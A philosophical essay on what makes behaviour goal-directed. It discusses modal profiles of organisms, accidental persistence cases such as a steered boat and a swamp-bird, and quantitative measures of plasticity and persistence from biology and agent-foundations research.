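Very little about an organism may stay the same as it grows, even though its growth seems to be directed at something. Stovall (2024), in *The teleological modal profile and subjunctive background of organic generation and growth*, offers a theory of what we mean when we call the activity of organisms purposive. He argues that growth and reproduction are robust under a range of influences characteristic of the species, and he sets out the relevant conditionals in a two-dimensional array. The array is a "modal profile" because it records what the organism would do, not just what it does. His examples are ferns, cacti, cheetahs and gazelles.

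A fern is a good test of atomism. It begins as a spore, which can lie dormant for years until it gets wet. The spore grows into a flat, green, fingernail-sized plant that produces eggs and sperm. A fertilised egg then grows into the leafy fern, which sheds new spores. The conditionals true of the fern differ at each stage. In a dry month, the spore would stay dormant, while the small flat plant would fail to reproduce because its sperm need water to swim in. A mature fern might lose its leaves and grow others from its underground stem.

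No single causal base lasts through the fern's life cycle, since a spore has neither leaves nor roots. The fern presumably has no intention or plan in the ordinary sense either. Its genes do last, but they are also present in a dead leaf, so they can't be the full explanation. The stages are joined because each produces the next, along a course that would have come out much the same under many other conditions. An atomist could say that at every stage the organism would end up shedding spores. But that is true of the spore only because of a long sequence of later stages, each with its own responses. Describing that sequence is more informative than repeating the final outcome at every moment.

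Stovall's appeal to influences characteristic of the species raises a question for system-property theorists, who want a system's goals to depend on its own organisation. A drought that a cactus would survive may kill a fern. If we need to know the species before we can say which conditions count, the conditionals for one plant depend partly on facts about other plants. A system-property theorist could try to infer the relevant range of conditions from the plant's own structure, such as the thickness of its leaves. That might work for drought, but it would be harder for a deformed seedling, whose structure may suit no conditions at all, even though it is developing badly by the standards of its kind.

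### Can goals be assigned one at a time?

The analysis is also atomistic in a way unrelated to time. It tests for each outcome separately, which assumes that each goal has its own set of conditionals. But what an animal would do to achieve a goal also depends on what it takes to be true and what else it wants. This is a familiar objection to behaviourist theories of the mind.

Suppose a fox can go to a wood on the left, where there are rabbits, or to one on the right, where there are grouse. Let *p* be how likely the fox takes a catch to be in each wood, and *v* how much it wants what lives there. On a simple model, it goes left if

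*p*(left) × *v*(rabbit) > *p*(right) × *v*(grouse)

The fox goes left. It may prefer rabbit and think a catch equally likely in both woods, in which case it is after a rabbit in particular. Or it may not care what it eats and think a catch more likely on the left, in which case it is after any meal.

More conditionals help, but they don't remove the problem. Suppose the fox would be equally ready to go either way if it could catch rabbits on the left half as often as grouse on the right. If it judges these frequencies correctly, it wants rabbit twice as much as grouse. If it overestimates its chances with rabbits by a factor of two, it wants both equally. The conditionals about where it would go are the same in both cases. We could study how foxes learn about frequencies, but then we would be using evidence about the fox's beliefs to identify its goal.

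Infants provide a real example. In a task made famous by the psychologist Jean Piaget, an adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it there. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches, and many infants reach for A again. The infant may want the toy and wrongly take it to be at A, or it may be repeating a movement that was fun before. Barandiaran and Rama think infants who make this A-not-B error do meet their requirements for goal-directed behaviour. They explain the error as a breakdown in coordination among the infant's goals and its learned patterns of movement.

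In their view, goals come in networks. Reaching for a cup is a means to drinking, which is a means to something further, such as staying alive. An organism can fail within one branch of the network, or because two branches conflict. If this is right, checking the conditionals for one goal in isolation will often mislead us. For example, a thirsty gazelle may not go to the water because a cheetah is beside the water. The conditional "if there were water nearby, the gazelle would go to it" is then false, though the gazelle still wants to drink.

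An atomist can reply that many systems are simpler than this. A thermostat has only one temperature to maintain and nothing to weigh against it, so that goal can be considered alone. For animals, a reductionist could instead assign goals and beliefs together, choosing the package that best fits everything the animal would do. This would still be a reduction to conditionals, provided that the reductionist could define "best fits" without mentioning purposes and that beliefs could be included in the package. More than one package might fit, however.

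The two kinds of atomism are connected, because a larger goal often explains why a gap belongs to a pursuit. Taken alone, the woman's night in Lyon is directed at getting some sleep, but it is part of the journey because she is sleeping in order to drive on. Louis's weeks in camp are likewise directed at gathering troops, but they are part of the campaign because he is waiting in order to win. If the woman had stopped in Lyon to see a friend and decided only at breakfast to continue, she would no longer have been on her way to Rome at three in the morning, even though she would have been in the same bed.

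## How can behaviour look persistent by accident?

A woman who drives from Paris to Rome gets there because she keeps steering toward it. Other things can end up where a persistent system would, though they aren't pursuing anything. A toy that rolls about blindly may hit the same target several times in a row. A hidden swimmer may push an empty boat back on course whenever it drifts. Chance might even assemble a bird that hunts as well as a falcon.

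These are different kinds of accident. The toy succeeds by luck, and the plasticity conditionals are false of it. The conditionals are true of the boat, but only because of the swimmer. They are true of the bird because of how it is built, but it is an accident that such a bird exists.

### Lucky success

Suppose that a wind-up toy rolls about a room in random directions until its spring runs down. It has no sensors, and wherever it starts, it has one chance in five of stopping at a lamp in the corner. If the runs are independent, the chance that it reaches the lamp from all of five starting points is

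(1/5)⁵ = 1/3125 = 0.00032

If we tested 10,000 such toys, about three would succeed from every starting point. Someone who saw only those three would see each one reach the same outcome by five different routes. The runs might even include apparent corrections, as when a toy bumps into a chair, rolls off at random and happens to go round it.

A definition that considered only what a system had actually done would count these three toys as having a goal. Considering what they would have done in other conditions gives a better result. From a sixth starting place, each toy would probably have missed, because its chance of success would still have been one in five. On average, fewer than one of the three would have succeeded.

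On Lewis's method, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part and its "then" part are both true, because the actual situation is closer to itself than any other situation is. The five lucky runs therefore make five conditionals true, one for each start the toy actually made, so the definition has to cover starts that the toy never made.

The toy also fails Barandiaran and Rama's requirement that goal-directed behaviour end appropriately. It stops at the lamp only because its spring has run down, and with a longer spring it would have rolled on.

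Someone who is really pursuing a goal can also reach it by luck. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, describes Andy, a terrible basketball player who throws the ball wildly at the hoop. The ball is going well wide until an onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch, which starts a fan that blows the ball in. Andy did not score intentionally, but he was certainly trying to score. If he had stood a metre to the left, he would almost certainly have missed. The conditionals are as false of Andy as they are of the toy, so this can't be the only reason for denying that the toy has a goal. Another reason is that nothing in the toy responds to where the lamp is.

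### The styrofoam dish and the steered boat

Finks and antidotes make a conditional false of a thing that has the disposition. A *mimicker* does the reverse by producing the effect of a disposition that the thing lacks. Lewis's example, which Tugby applies to goals, is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive noise when someone strikes it. A nearby man who hates styrofoam hears the noise, comes over and tears the dish apart. While he is within earshot, the dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile.

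Lewis's clause about the causal base does not exclude this case, because the dish would keep the property that makes it noisy, and that property would help cause the breaking. Lewis suggested that fragile things usually break by a direct and standard process, and the dish is not disposed to break that way.

The corresponding case for goals is an empty rowing boat on a lake. A swimmer hidden underneath wants the boat to reach a jetty. When the wind carries it west, she pushes it east, and when it catches in the reeds, she frees it. The boat would reach the jetty from almost anywhere on the lake and past most obstacles, but it isn't trying to get there.

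Appealing to a standard process works badly here, because plasticity includes reaching the same outcome by different routes. A falcon, for example, may dive on a pigeon or chase it into a wall. System-property theorists have a better answer. They never relied on conditionals alone, but also require a system to be plastic and persistent because of its own organisation. In Nagel's definition, the parts of the system compensate for changes. The swimmer's eyes and arms compensate for the wind and no part of the boat does, so the goal belongs to her, or perhaps to the swimmer and boat together.

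This answer depends on what we count as the system. Some missiles carry no target sensor, and a ground station tracks the aircraft and steers them by radio. The missile alone is like the boat, but the missile and station together are like a heat-seeking missile. A system-property theorist can accept both descriptions, as long as we say which system we mean.

Tugby also finds mimicry in a case without a helper. Ehring's bird of prey behaves as if its goal were to wound rather than kill. If the cause is the bird's own poor aim, requiring the organisation to be inside the system won't exclude the case. But the bird does not adjust its behaviour to ensure that it only wounds. If its prey were so frail that a scratch would kill, it would presumably strike just as hard, whereas a bird that wanted only to wound would have a reason to hold back.

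### Norm and the Martians

Outside help is more puzzling when the thing being steered has goals of its own. The philosopher Alfred Mele raised such a case in 2000, in a dispute over whether explaining an action by its purpose means giving its cause. Scott Sehon thinks it doesn't, and that we can identify a person's purpose by asking what the person would have done in other circumstances.

Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, illustrates the method with a man who walks to a café. If his purpose was to get out of his office, a stroll would have done just as well. If it was to meet his friends, he wouldn't have gone had he known they weren't there. Mele objected that even when such conditionals favour one purpose, they don't show that the man directed his behaviour at it, because someone could be manipulating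 him. Something factual has to make the conditionals true. Löhrer suspects that this may only repeat the causal view that Sehon rejects.

In Mele's example of manipulation, Martians move Norm's body in line with his plans. If Norm plans to fetch his hat, the Martians walk his body to it. Barry reports that Sehon discusses a version in which the Martians are benevolent and godlike, and want only to see Norm's plans fulfilled. They always cause him to intend and do whatever suits his goals, so if the hat had been upstairs, his body would have gone upstairs. Sehon replies that Norm's agency is still intact.

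Barry finds this puzzling. He thinks the Martians' wish to help, not Norm's goal, causes the movements. He argues that control requires at least the ability to adjust one's behaviour when things do not go as planned. Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) also emphasises control. According to *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Frankfurt distinguished actions from mere bodily movements by whether the agent controls the movement, not by what caused it.

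Barry's claim about causes seems too strong. The Martians move Norm as they do because of what he plans, so his plans are indirect causes of his movements. It matters more who makes the corrections. Suppose the door to the room with the hat is locked. If Norm notices this and decides to try the window, and the Martians merely carry out his decision, they are working like an artificial nerve, and it seems right to say that Norm is fetching his hat. But if Norm is daydreaming while the Martians notice the lock and take his body round to the window, he is more like the boat.

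Norm's body reaches the hat in both versions, and would have done so from other starting points too. To tell the versions apart, we need a conditional about Norm's own part in the process, such as whether his body would still have gone to the window if he had failed to notice the lock. Norm has the goal of getting his hat in both versions, but we can doubt whether his body's movements are his pursuit of that goal.

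Barry contrasts Norm with Marti, whose boyfriend Evan is a hypnotist. Evan makes her want to impress him and believe that buying hockey tickets is the only way to do it. She buys the tickets, but Barry denies that she does so intentionally. A system-property theorist would say that she is pursuing the tickets, however little freedom she had in wanting them, because if the ticket office were shut, she would look for another one without further help from Evan.

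### A hunter with no past

Marti's goal came from someone else's plan, but a system might also have goals that nobody gave it. In *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (1998), Koons imagines a swamp-bird that forms spontaneously and soars like other birds. If it also dived after pigeons, system-property theorists would say it was hunting, as they would of an accidental duplicate of a falcon.

This seems right, because the swamp-bird needed an enormous amount of luck to form, but its successes need no further luck. It is as likely as any ordinary falcon to catch the next pigeon, and someone who had not seen it form could predict its flight in the usual way. The toy, however, needs new luck on every run, and so does a robot that gets a new random program every second.

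Other philosophers give history a much larger role. In *Functions* (1973), Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. He wanted to separate functions from useful accidents. If a loose nut in an engine happens to fall where it corrects a badly adjusted valve, the engine runs better, but correcting the valve isn't the nut's function, since that isn't why the nut is there.

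Selected-effects theories explain a thing's function by natural selection among its ancestors. Millikan (1993), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, takes biological function to depend on evolutionary history rather than on current dispositions. A badly deformed heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, which is why we call the heart defective. A theory based only on what the heart would do now could not easily explain this.

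On these theories, the swamp-bird's wings do not have the function of enabling flight. Koons notes that Millikan and Fred Dretske accept such results. He finds them hard to believe and adds other objections:

- A new adaptation has no function when it first appears, because it has not yet helped anything to reproduce.
- The sightless eyes of cave fish keep the function of seeing for ever.
- If organisms had come into existence as the book of Genesis describes, their organs would have no functions.

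But these theories were mainly about the functions of parts such as wings, which are different from the goals of a bird's behaviour. Selection may explain why falcons hunt, but a particular falcon's goal is to catch a particular pigeon, which none of its ancestors ever chased. Someone could therefore accept that the swamp-bird's wings have no function and still say that it is trying to catch a pigeon. Millikan would find this harder to say, because she explores the idea that the categories of intentional psychology, such as belief and desire, are function categories. If they are, the swamp-bird has no desire for food. It could still have a goal in the sense that a missile has one, which doesn't require desires.

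Koons tries to keep the link between function and history without depending on any one object's past. He proposes that a part of a thing has a function if something with the same internal organisation would more likely than not have come about through the right kind of history. Things organised like birds almost always come from natural selection, so the swamp-bird's wings are for flying after all. A stone that happens to look like a crude arrowhead is different, because natural processes could easily produce that shape.

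The threshold has odd effects. If the chance that a stone of this shape came from a toolmaker is 49%, the stone has no function, but at 51% the same stone would have one. Koons means objective chances, not a count of actual stones, and it isn't obvious what determines them. The test might also exclude simple goal-seekers. If chance could easily produce a crude device that steered toward light, the device might fail even though it corrected its course perfectly well.

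### One mechanism behind all the successes

Plasticity conditionals can also be true by coincidence. A wind-up car might end up under the fridge whether we release it by the door, the sink or the window. From the door, it rolls down a slope in the floor. From the sink, a bent axle makes it curve left, and from the window, it bounces off a table leg. Each conditional is true and no one is guiding the car, but it isn't seeking the fridge. Bennett's condition, that an animal reliably does whatever would soon bring about its goal, could be true for a similar mix of unrelated reasons.

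A natural reply is that a single mechanism must explain all the successes. This requirement excludes the car and, if stated carefully, the lucky toy. The same spring drives every run of the toy, but it doesn't explain why the toy stops at the lamp and not by the window. The swamp-bird passes because its eyes and nerves explain all its catches. The steered boat also passes, because the swimmer causes all its corrections. So we also have to require the mechanism to be inside the system.

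This requirement is too strict for some real organisms, because the kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in a mammal's blood are separate mechanisms. We could count them as one mechanism because natural selection put them together, but then an accidental duplicate of the mammal would fail the requirement. It seems better to ask what the mechanisms respond to. The kidneys and muscles both respond to the amount of water in the blood, which is what they keep steady. The slope and the bent axle don't respond to the fridge, so if we moved the fridge, the car would still go to where the fridge used to be.

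### Behaviour that occurs because of where it leads

Charles Taylor and Wright approached the matter through what explains the behaviour. As Koons states their account, a piece of behaviour *B* occurs for the sake of an outcome *G* if and only if:

- *B* tends to bring about *G*; and
- *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The lucky toy's turns fail both conditions, but the boat's movements satisfy them, because the swimmer pushes it east when going east leads to the jetty. This is partly right, since the boat does move east for the sake of reaching the jetty, but the goal is the swimmer's. The account shows that a goal is involved but not whose it is, and it leaves the same question open about Norm.

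Whether the swamp-bird qualifies depends on how "because" is read. Millikan argues that the second condition makes sense only if it refers to the past, so that *B* occurs now because earlier instances of *B* tended to bring about *G*. Otherwise, she says, nobody has explained how a truth about the present case could cause anything in the present. The swamp-bird has no earlier instances, so on her reading its first dive would not be aimed at anything. Koons replies that the tendency of such behaviour to produce such a result is a timeless fact about what causes what, not a fact about the present, and he argues that timeless facts can figure in causal explanations.

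Even if he is right, this doesn't help much with the swamp-bird. The usefulness of diving played no part in how its nerves became connected, and Koons accepts that the powers of its wings played no part in its origin, so he needs the test based on probability.

"The bird turns left because turning left leads to the pigeon" could also mean that the bird would have turned right if turning right had led there. This reading requires no history, and the swamp-bird satisfies it. But it explains "because" by another plasticity conditional, so we would still need another way to exclude outside help.

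Koons also discusses natural processes that meet the two conditions without having goals. Ice in a crack in a rock can keep the crack open, and the ice is there because it keeps the crack open. A fast stream may keep its channel free of silt, which keeps the stream fast. Neither process is a coincidence, so excluding accidents isn't enough to establish a goal. Koons adds a further condition: a thing's functions must largely support one another, and this harmony must help to explain why things of that kind exist. Birds meet this condition, but the ice doesn't, because it has no such set of functions. A missile could also meet it, because its designers choose parts that work together.

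### Explanations or possibilities?

The tests so far combine claims about what would have happened with claims about why things did happen. In *Actual Control*, Heering (2020) separates the two. He asks what makes an action a response to a reason rather than a fluke. The view he calls modalism requires the reason and the action to go together across a range of possible situations. He prefers explanationism, which requires a single explanation of both that does not split into independent explanations of each. His subject is free action, but the contrast also applies to goals.

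Suppose that on a calm day the swimmer waits under the boat, ready to push, but a light wind carries it straight to the jetty. The boat would have arrived whatever the wind had done, because the swimmer would have pushed it there if needed. On an explanationist view, its arrival was still an accident, because the wind explains where the boat went, someone's building plans explain where the jetty stands, and nothing connects the two.

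The lucky toy's successes are accidents on this view too, since the toy's path and the lamp's position have separate explanations. The swamp-bird's turns are not accidents, because it turns left when it sees the pigeon turn left. The boat's movements are not accidents either when the swimmer really is pushing it, because she pushes it toward the jetty she can see. So this test, like the others, must be combined with a requirement that the system itself does the correcting.

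What a system would do may still matter when it has nothing to correct. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill, moved only by gravity. He does nothing because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He is still in control, apparently because he would brake or steer if the car went wrong. An explanationist could answer that he keeps his foot off the brake *because* he sees that the car is on course, so he is responding to the road even when he does nothing. On the calm day, the swimmer likewise holds back because she sees that the boat is heading for the jetty, so she is pursuing her goal while she waits, though the boat isn't pursuing one.

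## How can plasticity and persistence be measured?

On the calm day, the wind was already taking the boat to the jetty, so nobody watching could tell that a swimmer was ready to correct its course. An observer could find out by towing the boat sideways and seeing whether it came back. Experimenters studying plasticity and persistence likewise create some of the situations that the plasticity conditionals describe and record what the system does.

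### Designing the experiment

Before the trials, she should choose a candidate outcome, such as a rat's reaching the food at the centre of a maze. The wiki page *Defining optimization* discusses the worry that someone can claim afterwards that a system was aiming at whatever it ended up doing.

To measure plasticity, she releases the rat several times from each entrance and records how often it reaches the food and how long its path is. To measure persistence, she waits until the rat is under way, blocks a passage, and records whether it gets back on course and how long this takes. With a heated room, she could open a window for a minute and record how close to 20°C the temperature returns. She also needs to know what would happen by chance, since a toy that rolls about at random sometimes stops at the lamp.

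These trials are only indirect evidence for the conditionals. A conditional might say that this rat would have reached the food if it had started from the north entrance this morning. But the experimenter can only observe the rat starting from there this afternoon, when it knows the maze better and may be less hungry. She can use a new rat for each trial or put the entrances in random order, but she still has to assume that the rats, or the runs, are alike in the ways that matter.

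### Bacteria in a channel and a finger on a metal plate

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both properties into numbers. For persistence, they call a move good if it brings the system closer to the goal. Let *N* be the number of moves, *G* the number of good ones, and *R* the proportion of good moves that something moving at random would make in the same surroundings. Persistence is then

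*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

Something that moves at random scores 0 on average, and something that always gets closer scores 1. The correction is needed because in some surroundings even random movement is likely to bring a system closer to the goal. At the edge of a dish with food in the middle, for example, most of the available directions lead toward the food.

For plasticity, they did not simply ask whether the system reaches the goal from various starting points, because on an unbounded line or grid even a random walker gets there eventually. Instead, they asked how much longer the path becomes as the starting point gets further away. They plotted path length against starting distance, found the slope *S* of the best-fitting line, and defined plasticity as

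*Q* = 1 / *S*

A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra metre of distance adds four metres to the path, plasticity is 0.25.

Lee and McShea first applied the measures to the bacterium *E. coli*, using another laboratory's recordings of bacteria in a channel where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily toward one end. *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles, which turn it in a random direction, and its runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half second and calculated persistence separately for eleven bands of the channel. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were good, or 52.3%. With *R* at 0.5, this gives a persistence of 0.045, and persistence was close to 0.04 in most bands.

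To measure plasticity, they chose an arbitrary finishing line and used only the bacteria that reached it. The slope was 1.401, which gives a plasticity of 0.71. With a second line, where the chemical was more concentrated, the slope was 1.994 and the plasticity was 0.50.

Their other subject was a person looking for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. He started at the centre of a 17-by-9-unit grid and moved one finger along its lines until he found the source. Over 40 runs, his persistence at distances of up to about 12 units ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. It was higher within about 4 units of the source, where he could feel the heat. His plasticity was only 0.18, because the slope was 5.673.

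The bacteria therefore had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea take this to suggest that the two properties are partly independent and that goal-directedness may have several components, as intelligence might. As further support, they imagine a person who approaches a goal in tiny zigzags. Nearly all his moves bring him closer, so his persistence is high, but his path is so long that his plasticity is low.

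The imaginary case is more convincing than the measurements. Lee and McShea make little of the differences between the bacteria and the person because the tasks were so different. The bacteria's plasticity may also look too high. A bacterium that started far from the line and wandered was probably less likely to reach it before the recording ended, so long paths would be missing mainly from the distant starts. Lee and McShea saw no reason to expect a systematic error in the slope, and they used medians, which extreme values affect less. But leaving out the longest paths lowers a median too. For the person, they measured the starting distance in a straight line and the path in steps along the grid. A source 3 units across and 4 up is 5 units away but takes at least 7 steps to reach, so he could not have scored 1 even if he had known where it was.

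Neither experiment introduced an obstacle. Lee and McShea treat persistence as a tendency to move toward the goal from wherever the system is, since it doesn't matter how it got there. This works for a bacterium that a current has knocked sideways, but not for a rat at a long fence with food directly on the other side. Every move open to the rat increases its straight-line distance from the food, so *G* and *R* are both 0. Its persistence is therefore 0 whether it sets off round the fence or wanders about, although going round barriers is what Kodaj meant by persistence. The experimenter could instead measure distance along the shortest open route, if she knew that route.

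Lee and McShea list other limits:

- The measures don't apply to avoiding something, as when a rabbit runs from a fox, and would be hard to apply to unobservable behaviour such as thinking.
- They require many runs, a system that stays the same throughout, and knowledge of where the goal is.
- They count a small step toward the goal the same as a large one.
- They ignore any effect the bacteria have on one another.
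- The person tended to avoid the edges of the plate in order to search new ground, which raised his persistence in a way that *R* did not correct for.

Lee and McShea also don't offer a score above which a system has a goal. They intended the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. That restriction matters because a marble rolling down the side of a bowl through thick oil would go straight to the bottom and score 1 on both measures, well above the bacteria and the person. We could avoid this result by correcting for gravity as part of the surroundings, which would make *R* 1 and persistence undefined. But Lee and McShea say that what to correct for depends on what the measurer is interested in, so we can't use the formula to decide whether gravity is guiding the marble to its goal or merely pushing it.

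### Splitting the good entrance

Woodfield's objection that a finer description can make any behaviour look plastic is an especially serious problem for numerical measures. Suppose a maze has ten entrances and a rat finds the food from only one of them. Its success rate is 10%. If we divide that entrance into 91 positions and leave the other nine entrances whole, there are 100 starting points. The rat succeeds from 91 of them, so its success rate is now 91%, though neither the rat nor the maze has changed.

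Kodaj replied that we should describe the start, the route and the end at the same level of detail, or grain. If we divide each of the ten entrances into 91 positions, the rat succeeds from 91 of 910, which is again 10%. By the same rule, we shouldn't count a thousand routes just because a rat puts its paws down slightly differently each time it uses the same passage.

But using one grain throughout is not enough, because the grain can be too fine. If we describe the outcome down to the position of every whisker, no rat reaches the same outcome twice, and no behaviour counts as plastic. Kodaj says the end state and the activity leading up to it belong to the same level of reality. For a rat in a maze, this suggests describing both in terms of entrances, passages and pieces of food, which seems sensible.

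The right level is less obvious for a swimming bacterium. Lee and McShea counted half-second moves, and their result depends on this choice. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bacterium takes independent steps of equal size and that 52% of them are good. Its persistence is 0.04. If we instead count every 101 steps as a single move, the small bias adds up, so nearly two thirds of these longer moves are good and the bacterium's persistence is about 0.31.

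### How much should each case count?

Even at a suitable grain, we have to decide how much weight to give each case. Suppose the good entrance in a large outdoor maze is 9.1 metres wide and the other nine are each 10 centimetres wide. If we count entrances, the rat succeeds from 10% of the starting points. If we count 10-centimetre stretches, it succeeds from 91%. Each method uses the same grain for every entrance, so Kodaj's rule allows both.

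A similar problem arises when there are no entrances. Suppose food lies at the centre of a round field with a radius of 10 metres, and a rat finds it only if it starts within 5 metres. The rat succeeds from half of the possible starting distances but from only a quarter of the field's area.

We could weight each case by how often the system meets it, which would help predict how often the system will succeed. But the jammed heater in the cave would then get a perfect score, because it never meets the weather in which it would fail. If we instead weight all possible cases, we face the same problem as the proportional analysis of dispositions, because there seems to be no neutral way to weight them.

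Lee and McShea partly avoid the problem by reporting persistence separately for each band. The person scored 0.39 at 2 to 3 units from the heat and 0.15 at 5 to 6 units. The unweighted average is 0.27. Weighting by moves would give 0.17 if he had made ten times as many moves at the greater distance. An experimenter can report both values or state which weighting she used, but someone who wants to define goal-directedness by a single number has to say which weighting is correct.

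### Returning to a target

Researchers in agent foundations, who look for mathematical accounts of agents, have proposed definitions that resemble the system-property theory. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. We vary the system's configuration, both at the start and along the way, while keeping the target set and the laws of nature fixed.

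One of Flint's examples is a short computer program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate *x* and repeatedly replaces it with

*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

An estimate of 1 becomes 1.004 and goes on rising to about 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 5 while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.414. The program as written does not reach 1.414 from every first estimate, although Flint says that the first estimate can be any number. From −1 it goes to −1.414, the other square root, and from 100 it jumps to about −3,899 and then keeps moving further away. A basin of attraction may be smaller than it looks, which is a good reason to test starting points that are far apart.

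A fixed, well-built device can easily meet this definition, as the program does within its basin. A ball in a valley also meets it, though Flint considers this a weak case. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because it can then overcome barriers. A satellite doesn't qualify, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle doesn't qualify either, because the water begins in the target set and has no tendency to return if some of it gets out.

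Flint asks how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. He gives no single score, so comparing two systems still requires a way to weight the disturbances. He also asks how easily a tiny change would give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make a robot put a vase somewhere else, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different place. Ease of redirection doesn't reliably separate systems with goals from marbles, though, because redirecting a tree would require altering the DNA in all its cells, and a falcon would presumably be hard to redirect too.

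### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions came to have different effects. Testing this requires a different kind of experiment. We vary how the system's actions lead to outcomes, give it a chance to learn of the change, and see whether its policy changes.

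Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. If we change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, choosing left gives it a 0.7 chance. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and starts to choose left meets the definition.

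An ordinary thermostat does not adapt when the effects of its actions change. If we rewire the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Thermostats do respond to changes in the weather, but Kenton and colleagues count only adaptation to a change in what a system's own actions do. For the same reason, they generally don't count a program that has learned a policy by trial and error as an agent if the policy no longer changes after training.

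They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew that the heater cooled rooms would have built the thermostat differently. Sourbut (2022) makes a related point in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, which is that something can seem to deliberate without any machinery for deliberation, because the process that produced it deliberated slowly and built the results into its reflexes. This may explain why thermostats work so well, but system-property theorists can't use it to attribute a goal to the thermostat, because for them a system's goals depend on its own present organisation, not on its designers.

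### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues' method can give different answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. They also prefer to measure goal-directedness by degree rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. Their measure starts from Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do.

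To calculate the score, we choose a candidate goal and consider imaginary systems that pursue it with every possible degree of success but are otherwise as random as possible. We find the one that best predicts the real system's behaviour and ask how much better it predicts than random guessing does. In their version of the mouse example, there is no ice, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability *p*. Its score is

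*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2

where ln is the natural logarithm. The score is 0 for a mouse that moves at random, 0.19 for one that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 for one that always does. A machine permanently wired to turn toward the cheese would also score 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options, although Kenton and colleagues would not count it as an agent. So would a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we could give such a mouse a negative score.

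The measure handles one of Sommerhoff's cases well. A man who waves his arms at dawn scores 0 for the sunrise, because a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect.

But the score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one experiment, a simulated traveller had to cross a windy grid without being blown over a cliff. The best possible policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when it covered two, three and four squares. The larger goals gave lower scores because more policies would reach them, which makes success weaker evidence that the system is aiming at something. All these scores are much higher than the mouse's, partly because the traveller made many choices and each one adds to the maximum. Dividing a task into more choices can therefore raise the score, which is the problem of grain again.

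The choice of outcome matters even more. A toy that always rolls right scores 0 for reaching the cheese but 0.69 for ending up on the right. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system whose actions are fixed by its situation gets the highest score for performing those actions, if we allow complicated enough goals. They therefore treat a score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and warn that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare predictions in a similar way. They use two methods of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other, and divide the probability that the first produces the observed policy by the probability that the second does.

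MacDermott and colleagues hold the system's policy and environment fixed and vary the situations it meets, weighting each by how often the system meets it. Suppose the thermostat and the jammed heater can each add any whole number of degrees from 0 to 15, and the goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21°C. In the cave, where it is always 10°C outside, both add 10 degrees every time, so they get the same score, ln(16/3), or about 1.67. If the outside temperature is instead 6, 10 or 14°C equally often, the thermostat still scores 1.67, but the jammed heater scores only 0.06.

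MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation and suggest calculating the score under deliberate changes to the surroundings, as Kenton and colleagues do. That could distinguish the two heaters even in the cave, but someone would have to decide which changes to make and how much weight to give each.

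## Can observers be wrong about what a system is trying to do?

In the cave where the air is always 10°C, a visitor could easily mistake the jammed heater for a thermostat and conclude that it was trying to keep the room at 20°C. Another might mistake the thermostat for a jammed heater and miss its goal. Observers can also be right that a system has a goal but wrong about what it is.

### Three kinds of error

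People who thought that smoke rose in order to reach its proper place saw a goal where there was none. Observers can also be wrong about how a system pursues a goal it does have. The *Portia* spider makes detours to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and seems to study the ground before setting off. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view rather than planning its route. An observer who thought the spider had planned its route would be wrong about that but right that it was after the prey.

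Observers can miss what a system is trying to do. When predators come near, a piping plover drags a wing as if it were broken and leads them away from its young. A walker who sees only an injured bird misses this goal.

Observers could easily mistake the goal of Ehring's bird of prey, which regularly wounds the animals it is trying to kill. If it wounds nine animals for every one it kills, the hypothesis that it is trying to wound fits nine hunts out of ten, while the hypothesis that it is trying to kill fits only one. The forum post *Goal-directedness* describes a similar problem with a wasp that flies into a sugar-water trap. "It wants to be trapped" predicts the wasp's behaviour better than "it wants sugar". Likewise, a weak chess player who usually loses may seem to be trying to lose.

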